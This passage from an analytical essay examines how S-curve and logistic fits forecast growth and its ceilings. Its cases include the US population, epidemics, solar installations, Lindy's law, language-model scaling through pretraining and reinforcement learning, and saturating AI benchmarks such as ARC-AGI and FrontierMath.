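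Neither curve allowed for the baby boom. In *Implications of Prospective United States Population Growth in the 1960s*, presented in August 1960, Davis called the logistic curve's future course "wholly unbelievable". Americans had started marrying earlier and having more children. Between 1940 and 1959, the share of women aged 20 to 24 who were married rose from 51% to 70%. The Census Bureau also underestimated births. In 1950 it published three projections for the coming decade, and actual births exceeded the highest by 5%.

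In a 1925 address that Shulman reprints, the statistician Udny Yule pointed out that percentage growth on a logistic curve falls continuously from the start, so a population whose percentage growth keeps rising, apart from disturbances, is not on a single logistic curve. The curve later failed this test when American population growth rose from 7% in the 1930s to 14.5% in the 1940s and 18.5% in the 1950s. Yule suggested that such a population might be moving from one S-curve to another, as when a farming country industrialises.

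Pearl and Reed had said their curve would hold only if there was no "cataclysmic alteration" of circumstances, and the 1940 paper counted economic and social conditions among those circumstances. A trend toward early marriage would hardly count as cataclysmic, but a condition that broad can excuse almost any error.

But they were right that growth would slow. If the population had kept growing by 21% a decade, as it did from 1900 to 1910, it would have reached about 750 million in 2020. That is more than twice the actual figure, and proportionally further off than the logistic curve's forecast. A straight line would have been more accurate than either. Adding 16 million people every decade, the gain from 1900 to 1910, gives 268 million for 2020, which is 19% too low.

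### How much of the curve one needs to see

Logistic growth falls short of its original rate, r, by the fraction L/K, the share of the ceiling reached. Given the present growth rate, g, a fit therefore puts the ceiling at

K = L / (1 − g/r)

The estimate depends on the difference between g and r, which is tiny in the early years. Suppose the analyst knows r exactly but measures g with an error of 5% of r in either direction.

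| Share of ceiling reached | True ceiling, as a multiple of present level | Range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 10 to no ceiling at all |
| 10% | 10 | 6.7 to 20 |
| 25% | 4 | 3.3 to 5 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 1.2 to 1.3 |

For *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis fitted some 35,000 S-curves to artificial data they had generated. They recorded how the uncertainty in the ceiling depended on the length of the record and the precision of each data point. Their rule of thumb applies when the data cover at least half of the curve's range and each point is accurate to better than 10%. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), Modis estimated that he had also fitted 15,000 to 20,000 logistic curves to historical series in 22 years.

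The rule is hard to use, because a forecaster can't know that the data cover half of the range without knowing the ceiling. Absolute growth stops increasing at the halfway point of a logistic curve, so a halt in its increase may show that the data have reached that point, but a temporary slump can look the same. The American population grew by 17 million in the 1920s and only 9 million in the 1930s, so it seemed to have passed an inflection point, but it grew by 28 million in the 1950s.

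Pearl and Reed came close to meeting the rule's conditions. By their own estimate they had seen 47% of the range, and their census counts were probably accurate to within a few per cent. Their ceiling was still far too low. Debecker and Modis generated their artificial data from a logistic curve with a fixed ceiling, so their simulations measure only the error that comes from noise and short records. Nobody can know that a country's population or a technology will follow such a curve.

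### The turning point of an epidemic

Epidemics should be a much easier case, since biologists know why they follow S-curves. The standard model divides people into those who can still catch the disease, those who have it and those who have recovered or died:

dI/dt = (β · S/N − γ) · I

I is the number of infected people, S the number still susceptible, and N the whole population. An infected person infects β others a day when everybody is susceptible, and a share γ of the infected recover or die each day. The number of infected people stops growing when S/N falls to γ/β.

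Early in an epidemic S/N is almost 1, so the number of cases grows at the rate β − γ. Forecasters can therefore estimate β − γ from early case counts, but the turning point depends on the ratio β/γ. A disease with β = 0.2 and γ = 0.1 and another with β = 0.6 and γ = 0.5 both double about once a week at first, so their early case charts look the same. But the first peaks when half the population has caught it and eventually infects about 80%, while the second peaks when a sixth has caught it and infects about 31%. Doctors could tell them apart by finding out how long patients stay infectious, which is about ten days for the first and two for the second.

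Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) argue in *Predictability* that nobody can precisely forecast the turning point and end of a growing epidemic. Exponentially growing processes, they say, are inherently unpredictable, and nobody can calculate the turning point with certainty before the epidemic reaches it. In the published version, *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast*, they warn that models of this kind can reproduce past data remarkably well with suitably chosen parameters, but that this doesn't make their forecasts good. The logistic fits to the American census had the same weakness.

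An uncertain forecast that gives a range of dates can still help a hospital plan. But β also changes during an epidemic, because people stay at home when they are frightened or when governments tell them to. Scott Alexander claims in Astral Codex Ten that a few known quantities are enough to forecast an epidemic. His claim therefore seems too optimistic for the date of the peak, at least while people's behaviour is still changing.

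### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy policy, has made the best-known series of premature forecasts that growth would level off. The energy researcher Auke Hoekstra has for years published a chart comparing the IEA's projections of solar installations with what happened. According to *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, a post on the energy analyst Jonathan Koomey's website, the IEA's main scenario projected that yearly installations would stay at their current level. When installations grew instead, the next edition projected that they would stay at the new, higher level.

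Installing the same amount every year makes total capacity grow in a straight line. A logistic curve is nearly straight only around its inflection point, where growth is fastest, so if solar power follows such a curve, each edition's forecast implied that it had just reached that point.

| Forecast published | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 144 GW of all renewables a year until 2040 | 800 GW in 2025 |
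| 2021 | 145 GW of solar in 2021 | About 175 GW |
| 2021 | 162 GW of solar in 2022 | About 240 GW |
| October 2025 | Nearly 600 GW of solar in 2025 | 605 GW |
| 2026 | About 600 GW of solar a year, 2026–2031 | Not yet known |

The 2015 forecast comes from pv magazine's *IEA renewables forecast "inadequately low" includes "serious errors" says NGO* (2015). The two 2021 forecasts come from PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* (2021) and were already about 25% higher than the IEA's guidance from six months earlier. The outcomes for 2025 come from pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026).

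In the IEA's defence, its long-range figures are scenarios rather than predictions. The main one assumed that governments would carry out the policies they had announced and little more. That defence doesn't cover the 2021 figures, which were ordinary forecasts for the current year and the next. The scenarios also made assumptions about cost that had nothing to do with policy. The Energy Watch Group, a German-led campaign group, complained in 2015 that solar projects were already as cheap as the IEA expected them to be between 2025 and 2040. By Wright's law, even flat sales would have made panels cheaper and attracted more buyers.

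The IEA's latest forecast may turn out better. Yearly solar installations grew from 135 GW in 2020 to 605 GW in 2025, an average of 35% a year, but in 2025 they grew by only about 12%, according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA*. Nearly 370 GW of the 2025 total was in China, where developers hurried to finish projects before the government replaced fixed prices with competitive ones. pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reported that the IEA expected slightly slower additions for a few years after 2025. Solarserver's *IEA erwartet Zubau der Photovoltaik bis 2031 um 3.600 Gigawatt* (2026) reports that the IEA now expects about 3,600 GW of new solar capacity between 2026 and 2031, or about 600 GW a year.

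This forecast is another flat line, and the IEA's record is a reason to doubt it. But a slowdown is now visible in the data, as it wasn't in 2021. Alexander says that solar deployment grows at the same rate every year. That was roughly true when the IEA was most wrong, but it is no longer true.

### Lindy's law

In "The Sigmoids Won't Save You" (May 2026), Alexander gives three examples of forecasters predicting too early that a trend would level off. One is solar power. Another is the United Nations' projections of birth rates, which have repeatedly shown falling rates flattening out while actual rates kept falling. The third is a sigmoid fitted to measurements of AI capabilities.

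In all three cases, somebody predicted a slowdown too soon. Others predicted one too late, including the US Air Force officials who planned ever faster bombers and Kurzweil in his forecast of clock speeds. So the examples show that predicting a ceiling too early is a common mistake, but not that it is more common than predicting one too late.

Alexander recommends Lindy's law for trends whose causes nobody understands. It is the rule of thumb that a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He illustrates it with a visitor who knows nothing about a geyser except when it last erupted. If that was 100,000 years ago, the visitor shouldn't expect an eruption within the hour, but if it was ten minutes ago, one is quite likely in that time.

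He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so it was seven years old when he wrote. He concludes that it should continue for another seven years on average, with a 22% chance that it ends within two.

The 22% follows from two assumptions. The first is that the observer comes across the trend at a random moment in its life. If the trend lasts T years in total, its age is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to T, and the probability density of any particular age in that range is 1/T. The second assumption is a scale-free prior, which means that before learning the trend's age, the observer considers a lifetime of 1 to 2 years as likely as one of 10 to 20 or 100 to 200. That corresponds to a prior density proportional to 1/T. Multiplying the two gives a density proportional to 1/T² for every T greater than the present age a. The chance that the trend lasts at least x more years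 is then

a / (a + x)

A seven-year-old trend has a 7/9, or 78%, chance of lasting at least two more years and a 22% chance of ending sooner.

Under the same formula, seven more years is the median, not the mean. The chance of lasting at least seven more years is 7/14, or one half. The mean is the sum of the chances of survival over all future time. Over the next X years, that sum is 7 · ln((7 + X)/7), which grows without limit as X increases, so the mean is infinite. Lifetimes of thousands of years are unlikely, but not unlikely enough to keep the mean finite. Alexander uses both "on average" and "median" in the essay, but only "median" is correct.

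The formula is one of the Pareto distributions, in which the chance of lasting x more years is (a / (a + x))^k. Alexander's figure uses k = 1. The mean remaining life is a / (k − 1) when k is greater than 1, so taking "on average" literally would require k = 2. The table shows how much the choice of k changes the results.

| Chance that a seven-year-old trend ends within | k = 1 (median 7 more years) | k = 2 (mean 7 more years) |
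|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12.5% | 23% |
| 2 years | 22% | 40% |
| 7 years | 50% | 75% |
| 21 years | 75% | 94% |

Alexander admits he doesn't know what a Pareto distribution would mean for AI. Nothing about AI determines k, so the 22% comes from the assumptions.

### When the rule fails

A scale-free prior is reasonable only for someone who has no idea how long such things last. Old Faithful in Yellowstone, for example, erupts roughly every hour and a half. For a visitor who arrives 85 minutes after the last eruption, the rule gives a median wait of another 85 minutes, even though the geyser is about to erupt. Under Lindy's law, a trend becomes less likely to end in any given year as it gets older. A trend on an S-curve with a fixed ceiling becomes more likely to end, because each doubling brings it closer to the ceiling. Applying the rule to a technology therefore assumes that its age is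 better evidence of its durability than of how much of its potential it has used up.

The observer's timing may not be random either. People start to analyse a trend once it has become impressive, which on an S-curve is probably later than a random moment in its life. Aircraft speed, which grew exponentially from 1913 to 1965, shows how this can distort a forecast. Anyone applying the rule before 1939, the midpoint, would have predicted too early an end to the trend, and after 1939 too late an end. In 1965, an analyst using the rule would have given the trend even odds of continuing until 2017 and only a 4% chance of ending within two years. Forecasts made at random moments during the trend would have been too pessimistic half the time and too optimistic the other half, as the rule implies, but that didn't help people planning bombers in the 1960s.

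The start date is a choice, and it changes the answer considerably. Alexander says that AI has been improving dramatically since at least 2017, and calls 2019 somewhat arbitrary. Here are the results for several possible starting points, counting to 2026:

| Start of the trend | Age (years) | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin | 14 | 12.5% |
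| 2017, the earlier date in the essay | 9 | 18% |
| 2019, the date Alexander uses | 7 | 22% |
| Late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT | 3.5 | 36% |

Each date is defensible. Alexander's version of the rule measures a trend's age from the last time it changed shape, so somebody who thinks AI progress sped up recently should use a later date and expect the next change sooner. The 22% covers every way the present trend might end, including a further acceleration, so the chance of a slowdown alone must be lower.

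Knowledge of a particular limit should override Lindy's law. In 2025 renewable energy set a record for new capacity for the 23rd year running, so the law gives a 1 in 24 chance, or about 4%, that 2026 will end the streak. But Industrial Info Resources' *Global Renewable Electric Capacity Additions Dip in 2026* reports that additions are likely to fall in 2026. Anyone who knew that Chinese developers had rushed to beat a rule change would have put the chance well above 4%.

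Alexander would probably agree, since he offers the rule only for cases of true ignorance. His main argument is that anyone who claims AI will never reach some alarming level should either present a model of AI progress or explain why they don't expect the trend to continue for about as long as it already has. This is a fair demand to make of people who say only that exponentials end, but people who say AI will reach that level also need either a model or a reason to trust the default. Lindy's law also gives only a length of time, so predicting a level of capability requires knowing how fast the trend is rising.

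Alexander recognises that AI is not a case of true ignorance. He says that the forecasters who have studied its inputs most closely think developers can keep scaling up at the current rate for "another few years", and are unsure whether progress will then speed up. If a few years means three or four, they expect the present trend to last about half as long as the default of seven years.

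## Language models: from pretraining to reasoning

AI may already have gone through a change like the one from propellers to jets. Until 2024, developers improved language models mainly by scaling up pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a neural network learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Since then, they have put much of their effort into reasoning models, which they train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. If this was one S-curve succeeding another, pretraining should have been levelling off, and reasoning should have taken its place.

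### Scaling laws

During pretraining, developers track the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen before. Loss falls in a regular way as they use more compute, meaning more arithmetic operations in total:

L(C) = a · C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is compute, and a and α are constants that researchers estimate from training runs of different sizes. AI researchers call this relationship a scaling law. It is a power law, so it plots as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found approximately the same relationship for standard language models. Some versions add a constant for the inherently unpredictable part of text, and the loss cannot fall below that constant.

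Suppose that α is 0.05 and there is no floor. The table shows how much compute each further 10% cut in loss requires.

| Compute | Loss | Fall from row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – |
| 8.2 | 90 | 10 |
| 68 | 81 | 9 |
| 556 | 73 | 8 |
| 4,577 | 66 | 7 |

Each cut multiplies the compute by 8.2. Halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute as at the start.

Progress can still be steady over time if compute grows exponentially, just as it can under Wright's law if production does. Substituting C = C₀ · e^(gt) into the scaling law gives L = L₀ · e^(−αgt), so the loss falls by a constant percentage each year. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), compute for the largest training runs has been growing fivefold a year. With α = 0.05, that growth would lower the loss by 7.7% a year, or 55% in ten years. If developers instead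 increased compute every year by the same amount as in the first year, the loss would fall by only 17% in ten years.

Loss is only a proxy for what people want from a model. A small fall in loss might make a model much better at fixing software, or it might make no noticeable difference.

### Did pretraining level off?

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. This successor to scaling up pretraining arrived before most people heard that the older method was in trouble. Headlines that autumn declared that scaling was dead because companies were reportedly getting too little from larger pretraining runs, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts.

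GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, seemed to confirm the headlines. It was a very large pretrained model without o1's reasoning training, and many people found it disappointing. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller model from its rival Anthropic. It was also expensive. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* lists its price as $150 per million output tokens (words or pieces of words), ten times the price of the earlier GPT-4o.

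But GPT-4.5 was probably about as good as the old trend implied. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 used about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, and its scores were on or above the resulting trend. However, GPT-4.5 came out almost two years after GPT-4, and better training methods should have lifted it above a trend based on compute alone. The returns to compute may therefore have fallen somewhat.

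GPT-5 followed in August 2025, and Epoch AI thinks it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Developers had typically spent about a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training, the training that comes after it. Epoch AI estimates that the new reasoning techniques let them cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training performs no better than one with $20 million of pretraining and the same amount of post-training. The tenfold figure is rough and varies by benchmark. It also covers only the final training run, and OpenAI's total spending on research compute was rising.

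OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but according to Epoch AI, this would have required more experiments, data and time than OpenAI could manage with competitors catching up. Chips were also scarce. By You's estimate, continuing the trend of earlier GPT models would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months.

Pretraining therefore seems to have lost out to a cheaper alternative before reaching a ceiling, somewhat as fast bombers lost out to missiles, but unlike the bombers, it came back. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of gains came from post-training alone. *The AI Landscape* (Jordamøn, 2026), another newsletter, describes GPT-5.5 of April 2026 as OpenAI's first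 newly pretrained model since GPT-4.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the company's newest flagship to large bets on both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

Better evidence came in November 2026. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) discusses OpenAI's published measurements of how well its pretrained models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased model, predict computer code they haven't seen. Raschka concludes that pretraining has not levelled off. The measurements are self-reported and cover only code. Because they are plotted against dates, they can show that pretrained models kept improving but not how much compute each improvement took.

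The comparison with propellers and jets is therefore misleading in one respect, because a reasoning model starts as a pretrained model, while a jet aircraft doesn't need a propeller. Reasoning is more like an afterburner, which adds thrust to an engine that must already work well.

### Sigmoids fitted to reinforcement learning

Developers use reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models. They give a model problems with answers that a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model writes several solutions to each problem, a program marks them right or wrong, and training makes the model more likely to produce solutions like the right ones.

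Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied how performance grows with the compute spent on this. Their experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI chip. Most of them trained a model with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Every 100 training steps, they measured the model's pass rate on 1,000 mathematics problems that they had kept out of training. They fitted this curve:

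R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after compute C, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B measures how steeply the curve rises. The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of compute. If compute grows exponentially, its logarithm rises at a constant rate, so the pass rate follows an ordinary logistic curve over time.

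Khatri and colleagues tested their forecasts by fitting the curve to the first part of a run and then continuing the run. In their longest test, they fitted the curve to data up to 50,000 GPU-hours and continued training to 100,000. The fitted curve had a ceiling of 0.645, and the actual pass rate leveled off near 0.65. A power law fitted to the same data had a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean solving every problem.

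This is impressive, but the forecasts were made late on the curve. The published values of B and C_mid show what share of its total gain each run had made when the fit ended.

| Run | Fitted up to (GPU-hours) | Share of gain by then | Continued to (GPU-hours) | Share of gain by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, standard settings | 8,000 | 90% | 16,000 | 97% |
| 8-billion-parameter model, larger batches | 50,000 | 93% | 100,000 | 98% |
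| Llama 4 Scout, a larger model | 16,000 | 90% | 45,000 | 98% |

These fits used data covering about nine tenths of the S-curve, more than the minimum of half in Debecker and Modis's rule of thumb. They predicted the last few per cent very well. Forecasting whether AI has reached a tenth of its ceiling or half of it is much harder.

Each ceiling also applies only to a particular model, dataset and training method. The standard 8-billion-parameter run had a ceiling of 0.610. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens per problem raised it to 0.645, and switching to Llama 4 Scout raised it to 0.710. In an early version of the method, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A ceiling that a numerical fix can raise this much can hardly be the limit of what a model can learn through reinforcement learning.

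Two features of the experiments also made an S-curve more likely. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so it has to level off. Using more compute meant repeating the same problems, so part of the levelling off may reflect a shortage of new ones.

### Later tests of the curve

Two studies from 2026 examined training runs that were still far from levelling off. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model twice, once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics and programming. They fitted both the sigmoid and a log-linear law, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, with no ceiling. Both usually fitted almost perfectly, and the two curves were often nearly indistinguishable. When the researchers continued training to almost twice the compute, the mathematics run followed the log-linear law more closely,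 while the mixed run levelled off as the sigmoid predicted. The earlier data gave little basis for predicting which run would level off.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess as a low-compute substitute for general reasoning. They pretrained models of up to a billion parameters on human games, then trained them with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. They chose not to fit a ceiling on performance, because nobody can estimate one reliably until a training run is long enough to approach it.

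Their main result is that a model's pretraining loss predicted how well it would do after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and that models pretrained on more data improved faster during that stage. A language model they trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. As total compute grew, the best share to spend on reinforcement learning also grew. For the smallest model they compared, it rose from 5% to 32%. If these results hold for the largest models, better pretraining also raises the reasoning curve, and pretraining and reasoning should advance together.

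### Reasoning as a finite boost

One reason to expect reasoning gains to run out is that reinforcement learning may mostly make a model more reliable at things it can already do. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes the evidence for this view. Reasoning models beat the pretrained models they came from when each gets a few attempts at a problem, but the pretrained models often catch up when both get very many. If reinforcement learning only improved reliability, the gains would end once the model always succeeded at what it could previously do only occasionally.

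This view is probably incomplete. Cheng and colleagues compared 16 solutions to each problem from before and after training. The trained model used an average of 2.66 distinct strategies per problem, down from 3.24, which supports the view. But 12.7% of its solutions used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 attempts, though the original model might have produced some of those strategies in a larger sample.

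In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares the gains from using more compute for answering and for training, based on two charts of mathematics competition scores that OpenAI published with o1. Letting the model reason for longer, with 100 times as much compute per answer, raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The trend for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, so getting from 20% to 80% by training alone would take about 10,000 times the compute. OpenAI's chart for o1's successor, o3, is consistent with this.

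Such poor returns were still worthwhile at first, because reinforcement learning was a small part of the total. The next table applies Ord's reasoning to successive tenfold increases.

| Reinforcement learning compute, relative to pretraining | Total training compute rises by a factor of |
|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 1.09 |
| From 10% to 100% | 1.8 |
| From 100% to 1,000% | 5.5 |
| From 1,000% to 10,000% | 9.2 |

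Ord inferred from a chart shown at the launch of xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025 that the model had reached the 100% level, and he thought the other leading companies were not far behind. He estimated that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would then take about a million times as much total training compute.

The table implies that progress would slow sharply even if gains from reinforcement learning have no ceiling. Epoch AI cites an estimate that reasoning compute could grow tenfold every four months, and warned in September 2025 that such growth could hardly last much more than a year. Once reinforcement learning takes up most of the compute budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget. If the budget grows fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months instead of four. If every tenfold increase brings the same gain, progress from reinforcement learning slows to about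 a quarter of its earlier pace.

In October 2025 Ord concluded that letting models reason for longer was the only form of scaling left, and that developers may have "lost the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence". Longer reasoning is expensive because developers pay for it every time someone uses the model, while they pay for training only once.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make use of longer reasoning, but doubts the 10,000-fold figure and that the burden will last. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of its charts, which contain only a few data points. Training methods vary greatly, and in Khatri and colleagues' comparison the best method had more than twice the slope of a common older one. The cost of reaching a fixed level of capability also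 falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. Scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI adds that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small, cheap models.

Ord's wider conclusion now looks premature. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, and it credits pretraining for part of the model's progress. His narrower claim, that the easy gains from reinforcement learning were running out, may well be right. If they were, one would expect a return to pretraining, which Epoch AI had predicted for that reason. But OpenAI has not said how much each kind of training contributed, so outsiders can't confirm the claim or rule it out.

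### Will another method arrive in time?

Scott Alexander extends the argument in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He responds to people who think language models can never become AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people across all kinds of tasks), and who conclude that AGI is far off because it needs a new paradigm. He accepts for the sake of argument that a new paradigm is needed and asks how long it would take.

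He again answers with Lindy's law. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, so the law gives a median wait of nine more years for an equally important advance. Under the formula a / (a + x), there is a 25% chance that the wait ends within a third of the trend's age, or three years. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates from 2010, the median wait is sixteen years, with a 25% chance that it ends within about five.

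These figures are for the arrival of any advance of the right size, which might not supply what language models lack. Alexander's list of landmarks also has a long gap between the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 and deep learning in 2010. Someone applying the rule in 1970 would have expected the next landmark in about three years and given a 7% chance to a wait of forty years or more. Alexander anticipates this objection and answers that AI now has far more researchers. That is a good reason to expect shorter waits, but it doesn't come from Lindy's law.

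He also argues that companies have little reason to look for a new paradigm while scaling still works. If scaling stopped working, he expects "a few months of confusion" while they tried ideas they already had, after which progress would resume where it left off at the same rate. The arrival of reasoning models supports this view, but the stall in processor clock speeds counts against it. Chipmakers had plenty of money, ideas and motivation in 2004, yet clock speeds have not returned to anything like their old rate of growth, although computing kept improving by other means.

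Several readers objected in the comments on Astral Codex Ten. One cited the researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that a system trained to imitate people cannot learn continually from experience as people do. If he is right, more scaling won't produce this ability, and nobody knows how long a different approach will take. Another reader thought the obstacle was mostly practical, since companies replace their models every few months and have little reason to let each copy learn separately. A third complained that believers in rapid progress seldom compare their forecasts with the many technological predictions that failed.

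Some well-known researchers share the doubts about language models, but their claims differ. Sara Hooker, who runs the start-up Adaption Labs, told The Indian Express in *Making models bigger won't get us far, AI must adapt like humans* that "scaling laws are broken now" and that larger transformers no longer bring gains. OpenAI's measurements are evidence against that. Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, says that scaling language models will not lead to human-level AI. A falling loss doesn't refute him, because a model could keep getting better at prediction and still lack some necessary ability. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, but reports that several sceptics have left leading AI companies to build alternatives. Researchers are therefore looking for a successor while the old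 method still works, which should shorten any pause in progress.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also said he would bet that someone can find a new architecture that is as big an improvement as the transformer was. Marcus's *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* treats this as an admission that scaling has failed. But Altman was predicting a further gain, which he could expect whether or not the current method is near its limit.

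## Test scores with a fixed maximum

Most tests of AI models report the percentage of questions a model gets right, so no model can score above 100%. The record of best scores must level off eventually even if the models keep improving as fast as ever. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the whole curve with a simple formula:

score = σ(α · (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

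C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function with a ceiling of 1. A model with C = D gets half the questions right. The slope α is large when the questions are about equally hard and small when they range from easy to very hard.

Suppose ability rises at a constant rate, so that α · C increases by 1 every month. The monthly scores could then be 2%, 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. At first almost every question is too hard, then many become solvable at about the same time, and finally only the hardest are left. Real tests give less regular curves because their questions are rarely spread so evenly around a middle difficulty, but the curves all flatten at the top.

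One can undo the effect with Fisher and Pry's method, which converts each score p into log-odds:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α · (C − D)

If ability grows steadily, the log-odds rise in a straight line. The 100% maximum comes from the test and is not evidence that ability has a limit.

### ARC-AGI-2 in log-odds

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the model must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The table gives some of the best scores for AI models. The November 2025 score is ARC Prize's result for Claude Opus 4.5, and the last score comes from OpenAI's own table for GPT-6 Astra.

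| Date | Score | Log-odds | Points gained per month | Log-odds gained per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 3.0% | −3.48 | – | – |
| Nov 2025 | 37.6% | −0.51 | 5.8 | 0.49 |
| Feb 2026 | 84.6% | 1.70 | 15.7 | 0.74 |
| Jul 2026 | 92.5% | 2.51 | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| Sep 2026 | 95.0% | 2.94 | 1.3 | 0.22 |

Progress after February 2026 was about a sixth as fast as in the nine months before when measured in percentage points, and a little under a third as fast when measured in log-odds. The fixed maximum therefore explains part of the slowdown but, if the formula is right, not all of it.

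A few faulty questions could explain much of the rest. If 4% of the puzzles had wrong answers in the key, the highest possible score would be 96%. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) corrects for such a ceiling by dividing each score by the maximum before converting it to log-odds. With a maximum of 96%, the log-odds rise by 0.60 a month up to February, 0.25 from February to July and 0.64 from July to September, so progress would be fastest in the last period.

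There is some evidence against this explanation. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and at least two of them solved it, so few of the puzzles can be badly broken. But a few puzzles matter a great deal near the maximum score. The evaluation set in ARC Prize's competition has 120 puzzles, so the difference between 92.5% and 95.0% is three puzzles, which could easily be luck.

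The scores may also come from different sets of puzzles. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* distinguishes results from tests that ARC Prize runs and verifies itself on "semi-private" puzzles from self-reported results on public ones. Developers can train on public puzzles, deliberately or by accident.

A higher score can also reflect a bigger budget. In late 2025 the best entry in ARC Prize's competition scored 24% on a private set at $0.20 per puzzle, while Claude Opus 4.5 cost $2.20 per puzzle. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* leaves out systems that cost $10,000 or more to run and counts unfinished puzzles as wrong, so a model that could have done better with more money may not appear at all.

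So the slowdown after February may be real, but this test is poor evidence for it. *A benchmark is a sensor* argues that a test is sensitive mainly to abilities near the difficulty of its questions. By 2026 the best models were well past this test's range.

### FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3

Scores on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, followed the same course in fourteen months. The best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, but on a corrected set of 43 problems, because an audit had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Such errors may have caused some of the earlier failures. Astra then solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The log-odds of a perfect score are infinite, so they would not help measure further progress.

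ARC-AGI-3 tests models on unfamiliar interactive games. The best score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 30% in July. Scores also depend heavily on the test's setup. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with another harness that used features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context.

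On the standard harness (the software around the model), the best score rose by 5.8 in log-odds between March and September. Changing the harness raised the same model's score by another 6.4, to 99.9%. Plotting the 99.9% on the same line as the earlier scores would show a large acceleration that came mostly from the harness.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

When models score near the maximum on a test, researchers write a harder one. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only 1% on a mock competition called OTIS Mock AIME, according to Epoch AI. GPT-5 scored 87% on the mock competition and 25% on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath. The scores look like a series of S-curves, but each new curve comes from a new test and doesn't require a new technology.

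The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from these tests into one scale. It uses the formula above, with a separate ability C for each model and a separate difficulty D and slope α for each test. These values are fitted to reproduce all the scores as closely as possible. Scores from models that have taken several tests show how much harder one test is than another, so the index can compare two models that have never taken the same test. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests.

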